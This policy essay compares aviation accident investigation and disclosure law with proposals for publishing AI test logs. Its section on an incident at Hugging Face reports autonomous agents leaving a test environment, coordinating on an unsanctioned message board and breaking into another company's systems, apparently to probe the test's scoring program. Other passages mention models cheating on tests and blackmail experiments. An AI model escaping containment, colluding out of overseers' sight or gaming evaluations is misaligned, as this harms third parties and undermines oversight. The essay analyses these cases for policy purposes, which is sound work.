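The international rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces the annex's Standard 3.1, under which the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

These principles accumulated over decades. The list of amendments in *Annex 13* shows that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adopted the first edition in 1951. ICAO later added provisions on the objective of investigations in 1975, on publishing final reports in 1978, and on voluntary reporting without punishment in 2001.

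American law supports the principle with a rule of evidence. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a civil suit for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

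The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, define the document barred from lawsuits as the one containing the board's determinations, including probable cause. Litigants may still use the investigators' factual reports, so a victim's lawyer cannot quote the board's conclusion to a jury but can present many of the facts behind it. Because a test log resembles a factual report more than a finding of cause, copying the aviation rule would probably leave an AI company's log available to people suing it.

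Pilots' voices get stronger protection, because Section 1114(c) of the U.S. Code forbids the board to release cockpit audio or video. But the board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at its public hearing or when most of the factual reports enter the docket. A litigant who wants more must persuade a judge that a fair trial requires it, and the court must then restrict who can see or hear the material. AVweb's *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* (2026) reported that the board took its whole docket system offline in May 2026 over a problem with cockpit audio that affected its file on a UPS cargo crash.

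The board may disclose a company's trade secrets to the public to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. Its regulations allow this when the information is necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. If the company objects, the board decides whether to disclose them.

### Near misses and pooled flight data

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

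The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports them promptly. Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body other than the regulator.

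Since 2007, airlines have pooled data recorded on ordinary flights and safety reports from their crews in a later system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the pool for the FAA. An airline can compare its rate of badly judged landings, for example, with the industry's, but cannot see how individual rivals did. The raw data stays private because airlines supply it voluntarily and could stop if competitors or lawyers gained access. For similar reasons, Congress requires the NTSB, outside its accident investigations, to withhold voluntarily supplied safety information if the board finds that disclosure would discourage people from supplying more.

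This reasoning carries over to AI only in part. A pilot who files a report may be risking a career, and so might an AI engineer who admits leaving a safeguard switched off. Larkfield's log of 420 break-in tests, however, is a company's record of how its software behaved, and a law could compel the company to produce it. ASIAS is a closer comparison. It suggests that firms will share more detail in a protected pool than they would publish voluntarily, but it does not establish what a legal duty could achieve.

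Secrecy also means that fewer people can notice a warning. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In a preliminary report that March, the NTSB identified 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data to find this pattern before the collision. Outside analysts with the same data might have spotted it, or might have missed it among the hundreds of thousands of flights there.

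### Do airlines learn from each other's accidents?

Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* credits learning across the industry with much of aviation's improvement in safety. By its figures, fatal accidents fell from ten per 100 million miles in the 1930s to one in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. But airlines also acquired jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts over those decades, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning from each other's crashes.

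In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), a statistical study, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan analysed accidents and incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that generalist airlines, those with a broad range of operations, benefited from other airlines' experience. Specialist airlines benefited more when earlier errors had a variety of causes. That variety seems to have led them to search harder for explanations instead of simply blaming the pilot.

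*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, uses data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between careful and careless airlines do not distort the result. Airlines' safety records improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning.

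Both studies support the idea that firms learn from competitors' failures, but neither isolates the effect of publication. After a crash, the FAA can order every operator of an aircraft type to make the same repair, which will improve safety even at an airline where nobody read the report. The researchers also had no comparison group of serious accidents that the authorities kept secret.

The result on near misses gives reason to doubt that rivals would learn much from raw test logs. Even with trained safety staff, airlines failed to improve after events whose danger was easy to overlook. A rival reading Larkfield's 420 runs would have to recognise the few that mattered, and Larkfield would have little reason to help.

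### Aircraft tests and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers test a design before it may carry passengers, and the data from these tests is closer to an AI company's test log than an accident report is. Manufacturers use the data to show the FAA that the design meets safety standards, and the FAA delegates some of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Most of the detailed data never becomes public.

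The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer withholds safety test results. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had found the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without making clear to the officials responsible how powerful the software had become.

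A complete test log would have included that simulator session. If airlines and pilots' unions had been able to read the log, some would probably have asked what MCAS was and why the manual did not mention it. They had a strong interest in checking because pilots' lives depended on the answer.

Other information stayed private between the crashes. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The public learned of that estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. In October 2019, seven months after the second crash, Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first, which shows that even a careful, independent investigation can finish too late to help prevent the next crash.

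The case for publishing every test result is weaker than this history may suggest. The most direct failure was that Boeing kept important information from its regulator. If the FAA had known everything Boeing knew, it might have demanded a redesign without publishing anything. Congress took roughly this view in 2020, when it passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA.

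Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for the technical documents behind the FAA's decision to let the MAX fly again. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA could withhold them as Boeing's confidential commercial information. A law that made AI companies publish complete test logs would therefore go well beyond what American law requires of aircraft makers. The MAX is a reason to consider such a law, but aviation has no working example of one.

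### The Uber crash and what followed

The NTSB has tried to extend oversight of self-driving cars beyond accidents to the safety plans that come before them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board also faulted Uber's procedures for assessing risk and supervising its drivers.

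The docket made public part of Uber's testing history that the company had not volunteered, but only after someone had died. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes over the preceding 18 months, although in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require companies to submit a safety self-assessment if they were testing or planned to test automated cars on public roads. It also wanted NHTSA to judge whether the safeguards in these assessments were adequate. Companies could already submit assessments voluntarily, but many had not.

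In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes but did not require them to submit safety assessments. A summer 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that the order leaves out near misses and sensor failures. Tesla's descriptions of its crashes are redacted in NHTSA's public database.

A company that writes its own incident report can also omit the worst part. In October 2023 a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to the essay, Cruise submitted a crash report that did not mention the dragging. An investigator with the power to demand the car's recordings would have been much more likely to discover the omission.

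The essay proposes that when one company's cars show a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA should be able to make every other company test for it, fix it and demonstrate the fix by a deadline. The FAA has a similar power over aircraft. The proposal would address the problem that, with publication alone, a rival can read about a failure and still decide not to test for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

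The best-documented AI equivalent of an aviation accident happened in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been running an internal test of the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity switched off, and at least one of the underlying models was unreleased.

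OpenAI's first account left important gaps. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed questions that they and other outside experts wanted answered: how difficult it had been for the agents to leave the test environment, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given them, how quickly OpenAI detected the break-in, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and what it would change before restarting the tests.

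On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. According to OpenAI's report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered a week later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably involved. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, described its work as a brief independent investigation. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

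In July, Arnold and Llerena described the agents as breaking in to obtain the answers to the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more securely would not remove an incentive to investigate the scoring.

OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to publish any of this. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met the state laws' narrow definition of a reportable event. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary, and officials would have kept it confidential.

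An independent board would have had powers that METR and Redwood lacked. It could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records, questioned employees under oath and demanded evidence that the company preferred not to share. OpenAI and Hugging Face could both have been parties to the investigation, so experts from Hugging Face, the victim, could have examined the evidence alongside OpenAI's. The board would have placed the factual reports in a docket, and it could have addressed recommendations to every frontier developer and published their replies.

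It might also have been slow. The outside researchers reported about six weeks after the attack, whereas the NTSB usually takes at least a year. AI companies can replace their leading models in that time. A board for AI would probably need to publish preliminary facts within weeks, as Annex 13 requires, and its full analysis later.

The United States has tried a weaker version of such a board for computer security. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB and staffed by government officials and industry experts. The board could not issue subpoenas. The department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Because an administration could dismiss its members so easily, the board lacked the independence that makes the NTSB useful.

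The Hugging Face case also provides the strongest argument from aviation for opening a test log. The harm occurred during a test, so the log was the accident record. The agents' messages resembled a cockpit recording, except that there were no pilots whose privacy needed protection. Some messages might still have helped criminals. When a test harms nobody outside the company, its log is closer to Boeing's simulator data, and the case for publishing it needs a basis other than accident investigation.

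### What an AI accident board would need

A board first needs to know which events to investigate. Under Annex 13, an event is an aircraft accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft sustains damage that would normally need major repair, or if the aircraft is missing or inaccessible. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The harms they discuss include a $25.6 million fraud, the deletion of a company's code and the spread of election disinformation. One team of investigators would have trouble covering all of these, and a fraud may involve an AI system without revealing any fault in it.

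Aircraft also share designs, so a crash of one can reveal faults in many others. After an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330 and A340 aircraft. An AI developer cannot install a rival's fix so easily, because its model has different weights, training and safeguards. Still, some failures recur across models. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Recommendations about behaviour, such as checking whether agents can reach the scoring program, could therefore apply to many developers.

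Proposals for AI have borrowed different parts of the aviation system. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, designed an investigation process for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which exempts companies from some state rules while they test products. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that officials, developers and industry experts would look for root causes together, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. This process copies the party system but relies on companies' pledges, whereas the NTSB can issue subpoenas. It would also cover only companies that wanted Utah's exemptions.

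Other proposals focus on collecting reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) recommends that reporting start out mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser harms, because a broad or vague duty could produce superficial compliance or flood the system with poor reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that reports include near misses and the results of safety evaluations. Developers would send these to government, other participating developers and independent experts, but not release them to the general public.

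Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, doubt that one system can both help companies learn and hold them to account. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes, as aviation has with NASA and the FAA. For AI, this would mean that companies give confidential near-miss reports to an agency without enforcement powers. The regulator would then need other evidence of violations, such as mandatory reports of serious incidents and its own inspections.

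## How a duty to publish changes how much a firm tests

If a law made every safety test result public but left testing optional, a developer could comply by running no tests and never finding out whether its model was dangerous. Results exist only if a company decides to test, whereas an air crash leaves wreckage for investigators to examine, whatever the airline would prefer.

Economists have studied this problem for sellers in general since the 1980s. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller may choose not to test if it has to publish the results, but will test and publish if it is free to keep them private. They called this result paradoxical.

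### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 20 if it is not. Each is equally likely, and nobody knows which is true, but the seller can find out with a test that costs 5. The law requires sellers to publish any result they have, and all of them comply. Buyers therefore know that a product with no published result is untested, and they pay the average value, 60. A seller that tests gets 100 half the time and 20 the other half, which also averages 60. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves 55, so the seller does not test.

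Without the duty, a seller can test in secret. If buyers still paid 60 for a product with no published result, the seller could charge 100 after a good result and pass off a bad product as untested for 60. That averages 80, or 75 after the cost of the test, which beats not testing. Buyers who work this out will assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so they will pay only 20. A seller that has not tested would also get only 20, so it tests and ends up with 55 on average after paying for the test.

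Under the duty, buyers no longer suspect a seller that publishes nothing of hiding bad results, and this suspicion had made testing worthwhile. Even if buyers naively pay 60 when a seller publishes nothing, a seller without the duty still tests, although it then hides the bad results.

Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing is free. A seller under the duty then neither gains nor loses by testing, so even a small cost would lead it not to test. Without the duty, if the test costs 30, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. If they think nobody tests, a seller earns 50, after paying for the test, by testing secretly and 60 by not testing, so nobody tests. If they think everybody tests, a seller earns 30 by testing and 20 by not testing, so everybody tests. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a Federal Trade Commission working paper, also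 found that many levels of testing are possible when tests are costly. In his model, firms free to hide results never test too little, and may test too much.

Firms can test too much because some tests benefit nobody. In the example, buyers take the product whether it is safe or not, so the test only changes what they pay, and the 5 spent on it is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of mere foreknowledge from information that can raise an item's value. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

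Safety tests can raise a product's value, because a developer that finds a fault can often fix it. Suppose the seller could turn a bad product into a good one for 20, but only if a test had revealed the fault. Under the duty, testing would bring the seller 100 half the time and 80 the other half, less the test's cost of 5, for an average of 85. The seller would test even though it had to publish. A duty to publish is therefore most likely to discourage tests for problems that the firm does not know how to fix, or would not pay to fix.

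Sellers also tend to have some idea of whether their product is safe before they test it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty to disclose no longer produces the ideal outcome when sellers start out knowing more than buyers. Suppose half the sellers correctly put the chance that their product is safe at 80% and the other half correctly put it at 20%. Under the duty, the optimistic sellers test because they expect to sell for 84 if they do, or 79 after paying for the test. Buyers realise that the untested products belong to the pessimistic sellers and pay 36 for them. A pessimistic seller that tests can expect only 36 minus the cost of the test, so the products most likely to be unsafe go untested.

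### If the firm has to pay for the harm

In these examples, buyers bear the harm themselves. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines what changes when the firm is liable for the harm. In the paper's model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is. The cost of learning this varies between firms, and customers cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing knows how harmful its product is.

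When firms aren't liable for harm, they learn less under a duty to publish, because they can no longer hide bad news and customers no longer value a product less because its maker hasn't tested it. Whether society gains is uncertain, since customers hear about every danger that firms discover, but firms discover fewer, and some safe products are never shown to be safe. Firms also have too little reason to test because they can't charge customers for everything the information is worth. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a result that a firm must publish is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

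Liability for negligence does not change these conclusions. Under that rule, a firm pays only if it took less care in making the product than the courts require. The firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so customers still bear the harm. Strict liability, under which the firm pays however careful it was, makes the duty to publish irrelevant. Customers know they will be compensated, so a bad result does not deter them from buying, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm still has some reason to test, because it pays for the harm. If customers can protect themselves by using the product carefully, and lose their compensation when they don't, the firm also has a reason to publish bad results.

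Strict liability might therefore substitute for rules about publishing test data, but only if the firm can pay for the harm it causes. A catastrophe could cost more than any AI developer owns, and a firm has little financial reason to investigate losses beyond what would bankrupt it. The case for relying on liability is more convincing for smaller harms, such as the attack on a hospital in the Larkfield example.

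### Stricter enforcement and hidden tests

A duty to publish needs enforcement, which itself affects how much a firm tests. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm whose test may come back good, bad or inconclusive. The firm can hide a bad result but cannot invent a good one. If it publishes nothing, an agency inspects the product and may find a danger. If the agency finds one, it also learns whether the firm already knew, and fines the firm if it did.

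Suppose a firm gains $100 million in profit by hiding a bad test result, and loses that profit if the agency catches it. If the agency catches half of all concealments, a fine of $100 million is just enough to cancel the expected gain from hiding the result. If it catches one in five, the fine has to be $400 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be enough on its own to deter this firm only if the state caught about 99% of concealments. A real company would also worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

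In the model, raising the fine or the number of inspections reduces selective reporting, but it also reduces testing. A firm that had planned to hide bad results now risks a larger penalty if it tests. A firm that would have published honestly also gains less from testing, because buyers trust a product with no published results more once inspectors have checked it and found nothing hidden, so an untested product sells better.

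How much a firm still tests under the duty depends on what proof of safety is worth. In the 100/20 example, the duty stops testing altogether because the price rises exactly in step with buyers' confidence. Suppose instead that many hospitals refuse to buy anything unproven, so an untested product sells for 40 while the other prices stay the same. Testing still brings 55, so the firm now tests even though it must publish. Dahm and colleagues say that enforcement improved welfare in most of the examples they tried. But they also constructed one in which allowing some concealment was better than either perfect enforcement or no duty at all. In that example, one policy had to cover several markets, and strict enforcement would have ended testing in one of them.

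*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) finds that openness about testing can lead a company to test less, even when tests are free. In her model, a company gathers evidence up to a deadline, and a regulator then decides whether the product stays on the market. Both would withdraw a product they knew to be dangerous, but the regulator needs less evidence of danger to do so.

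Suppose the regulator would withdraw a product if the estimated chance that it is safe fell below 80%, but the company would do so only below 30%. The estimate starts at 85%. More testing might prove the product safe or dangerous, but as long as it proves neither, the estimate gradually falls. If the regulator can see the results, the company stops testing when the estimate reaches 80%, because further inconclusive results would lead the regulator to withdraw the product. If the company can test in private, it continues until the deadline. If it then finds proof of danger, it tells the regulator, because it now wants to withdraw the product too. Private testing therefore catches some dangerous products that would otherwise go undetected, and both sides are better off.

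Private testing helps the regulator only if the company's and the regulator's standards are far apart and the regulator is initially inclined to leave the product on sale. When the standards are close, the company tests just as much in the open, so the regulator does better by seeing everything. Private testing also brings no benefit if the company does not care at all whether the product is safe. When the standards differ widely, the regulator does best by seeing the full record only some of the time, as in a random audit, and it should look less often as the gap widens.

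None of the three American state laws gives officials a general power to withdraw an AI model over a worrying test. The European Commission can recall one, so the theoretical model fits Europe better. Bad publicity might have a similar effect to a recall in either place.

### What a minimum test, a plan and a log each add

All these results assume that the firm can choose how much to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require firms to publish what they find. In the 100/20 example, a law that required the test would leave the seller with 55, and the seller could no longer lawfully say it hadn't tested.

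Governments already require some product tests. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. They must check that a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Polinsky and Shavell use these rules to illustrate how limited knowledge restricts what regulators can sensibly require. A list of compulsory AI tests would have the same weakness and go out of date much faster than a bicycle standard. Golding adds that compulsory testing may raise or lower welfare, depending on whether the improvement in quality is worth the cost of the tests.

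Publishing test plans without a required minimum could lead firms to test less. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, point out that if buyers can always see which test a seller chose, and tests cost money, the seller would rather not test. The reasoning is the same as in the 100/20 example. Buyers can see that a seller whose public plan contains no tests has no results to hide, so they pay 60.

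| Rule | Seller's average if it tests | If it does not test | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 55 | 20 | Tests |
| Duty to publish any result | 55 | 60 | Does not test |
| Public plan, testing optional | 55 | 60 | Does not test |
| Required test, duty to publish | 55 | At most 60, less the penalty | Tests if the penalty is certain and above 5 |

Once the law requires some testing, a test plan fixed in advance becomes much more useful. Outsiders can use it to spot dropped tasks, such as the two Larkfield left out, and to ask whether the team kept to the planned conditions. It also stops Larkfield from raising the failure threshold from eight solved tasks to ten after seeing that the model had solved nine.

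The plan would not reveal that Larkfield had started three rounds. Repeating rounds can seriously mislead readers, because AI test results vary from run to run. Suppose a model is dangerous enough to fail a properly run round 80% of the time. A developer that runs five independent rounds and reports only the best has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. The published result would follow the plan and every number in it would be true, so readers would need a log of all five rounds to see that the pass was luck.

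A log is hard to interpret without a plan. Larkfield's 420 runs include 30 from an abandoned round, and a reader cannot tell whether the team stopped because of a technical fault or because the model was doing too well. If the plan had specified when the team could abandon a round, the reader could check. Firms also have to publish the results of a test, as well as the fact that it took place. Dahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which public registers of clinical trials did not by themselves stop selective reporting.

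### Europe's rule for food-safety studies

In food regulation, the European Union already requires companies to announce safety studies before they run them. Companies that want approval for a pesticide, a food additive or a genetically modified crop pay for most of the safety studies themselves. In 2017, more than a million people signed a petition asking for a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate and for regulators to rely on published studies. Partly in response, the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which took effect in March 2021.

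A company must now notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of each study it commissions to support an application, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. The laboratory must separately notify EFSA of the study and say who commissioned it. A company can therefore hide a study only if the laboratory also stays silent.

EFSA penalizes violations by delaying applications. If an application relies on a study that was never notified, or omits one that was, EFSA treats the application as invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can reapply after notifying or submitting the study, but EFSA then waits six months before checking whether the new application is valid. If EFSA discovers the omission during its assessment, it suspends its deadline until six months after it receives the data. For a company with a product waiting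 to go on sale, a six-month delay may well cost more than a $1 million fine. Officials also do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, researchers based in Sweden, compared the studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had submitted to American and European regulators. Companies had given 35 studies to the American regulator but had not given nine of those to the European authorities. European law already required companies to submit such studies, but before the rule, officials had no list of studies to check applications against.

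There is much less evidence about the rule's own effects. A count of notifications or rejected applications would show how companies handle the paperwork, but not whether they now commission fewer studies, which is the danger in the economic models. The rule took effect across the EU on one date, so researchers have no obvious group of unaffected European applicants for comparison. The cross-check is also incomplete, because laboratories outside the EU have to notify studies only where an agreement with their country requires it.

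The rule is a useful but incomplete model for AI. A study's title and scope don't specify what would count as failure. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it has received a matching application and decided which parts of the studies to disclose, so the public learns nothing about a product that the company abandons. The cross-check would also be harder to copy, because Larkfield runs its own break-in tests and has no laboratory to report them. Outside evaluators could notify a regulator of the tests they run, and perhaps companies that rent out computing power could do the same for large test runs, but for most tests the regulator would still have to rely on the AI company's own report.

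The sanction works because a food company needs approval before it can sell. American frontier developers don't need approval, so a state would have to create the delay, for example by forbidding release until complete results had been public for 30 days.

### Would AI developers really test less?

The seller in the 100/20 example tests only to influence what buyers pay. AI developers have several other reasons to test. They measure their models constantly during training to find out whether the latest change helped, and a test of whether a model can break into a network also measures programming skills that they sell. A developer that gave up such tests would be building its product without knowing how well it works. Developers can also respond to many bad results by adding safeguards, and the repair example suggests that they would keep looking for faults they can fix.

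Liability could lead a firm to test more or to test less. If a customer sues Larkfield for negligence, thorough testing helps show that it took care. But the log may also show that Larkfield knew about nine successful break-ins, while a rival that never tested can deny such knowledge. A court might decide that a careful developer would have tested, in which case the rival's ignorance would be no defence. Firms have less incentive to avoid testing the more firmly courts take that view.

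The existing laws limit that incentive too, since large developers in California can hardly claim to have assessed nothing. They can still choose which tests to run and how far to pursue an odd result. A duty to publish logs would probably have little effect on routine capability measurements, but more on optional experiments that look for unexpected behaviour. No law required Anthropic's blackmail tests, for example, and no customer would have missed them, but they produced hostile headlines. An executive who knew every such experiment would become public might well approve fewer.

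*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a similar trade-off for outside evaluators who work inside a company. Developers may be more willing to let evaluators in if the findings stay unpublished, but then the public cannot judge the review, and developers face no public pressure to fix the problems it found. One possible arrangement gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report.

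No one has directly measured how a duty to publish affects the amount of testing AI companies do. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires only summaries. Without testing logs from before and after the law took effect, nobody outside the companies can measure whether testing has increased or decreased.

### Ways round the duty

A firm that must test and publish the results can still choose a test that is unlikely to reveal much. DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers who design their own tests tend towards simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. If a regulator raises the pass mark, buyers learn more from a pass. When testing is costly, a higher pass mark also leads fewer sellers to test, which saves money but leaves more products untested. That saving is harder to justify when the test is meant to find dangers.

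An AI safety test that is easy to pass often looks demanding, because the developer passes when its model fails at a task such as breaking into networks. The developer can therefore set tasks that almost nobody could complete, cut the time limit, as Larkfield did, or give the model poor tools. A legal minimum would have to specify the conditions of the test as well as its subject, including how much time and help the model gets.

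Writing a vague plan takes even less effort. Larkfield could promise to "assess cyber risk by suitable methods" and define failure as "a substantial increase in danger", and no result would contradict the plan. A stricter rule might require a plan precise enough that two strangers, working independently from the plan and the log, would reach the same verdict. That standard would suit a count of completed break-ins better than a judgment about whether a model is deceitful, so developers could fairly object if the law forced every kind of test into the same form.

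A firm can also call a bad result inconclusive. In Golding's model, a firm with a bad result labels its product "quality unknown", and customers cannot distinguish it from a product whose test really was inconclusive. The more often tests are inconclusive, the more bad results firms can hide. By his formula, if customers are indifferent to risk and a quarter of tests are inconclusive, firms conceal every result in the bottom third of the quality range. Golding argues that a reputation for honesty is a weak safeguard because an occasional false "unknown" is hard to notice. Many AI tests are new and unreliable, so "inconclusive" will often be true. A log would at least let outsiders judge whether it was true in a particular case.

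The hardest evasion to prevent happens before the official record begins. One of Larkfield's engineers could try the 40 tasks informally, see that the model solves nine, and then help write a test plan that omits those nine. Every document the company then published would be complete and accurate. A timestamp could prove that the plan existed before the official test, but not that nobody had already tried the tasks.

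The law could define the log to include every run of a break-in task on a covered model, whatever the company called the run. Much of this information already exists, since companies' computers can record such runs automatically. But if every informal attempt became public, engineers would have a reason to stop making them, and informal attempts are often how people discover that something is wrong. Herresthal's result about partial observation suggests a compromise in which the company would publish every run from a planned test and keep the informal runs in a record that an auditor could open at random. The auditor would need the power to inspect the company's computers, because a company that rehearsed its tests in secret might also leave the rehearsals out of the record.

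## How published results change rivals' spending on safety

Mandatory publication lets AI developers see their competitors' test results, and they may respond by spending more on safety, spending less, or changing when they release their models. If customers compare the results and favour the safest firm, every firm has a reason to improve. A firm might also delay its own model to learn from the problems a rival has after release. Or, if it learns that a rival is barely ahead, it might cut its own testing short to overtake.

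The evidence on customers comes mainly from restaurants. The evidence on waiting and racing consists mostly of theoretical models, which show what firms would do if the models' assumptions held.

### Customers who compare firms

The restaurant grades that Los Angeles County introduced in January 1998 are the standard example of disclosure that makes firms improve. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and a card in the window showed the score as a letter, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared, and estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants had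 also become cleaner.

The hospital data mattered because inspection scores alone are weak evidence. An inspector who knows that a score of 89 will put a B in the window may award 90 instead, which raises the average score without making any kitchen cleaner.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined whether Los Angeles's restaurant grades had reduced food poisoning. They used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that the law requires doctors to report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading, so hospital admissions there were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Other counties in Southern California showed the same apparent improvement, although none had changed its grading. The grades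 therefore probably did not cause the drop in food poisoning that economists had long credited to them. Diners may still have paid attention to the grades, but the best evidence that this made food safer no longer holds.

Published AI test results could also improve without the models becoming safer, as Larkfield's may have done when the team halved the time limit. To learn whether competition over test scores makes models safer, researchers would need a separate measure of harm, such as the number of successful attacks that used each company's model. They would also have to allow for other causes, as Ho and his colleagues did with the outbreak.

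Diners had a personal reason to care because they could fall ill, whereas AI companies' customers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to others. Insurers could correct this by charging careless developers higher premiums, but they only care about harm that their clients would have to pay for. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to use test results to set premiums for it. Investors would care about lawsuits and lost sales, but they too lose nothing from harm to strangers unless the company must pay for it.

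### A model provider and its business customers

Many buyers of AI models are competing companies that build products on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several such firms. Its example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

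The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and each agency decides how much further training to pay for. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. Safety training reduces the number of accidents, with diminishing returns.

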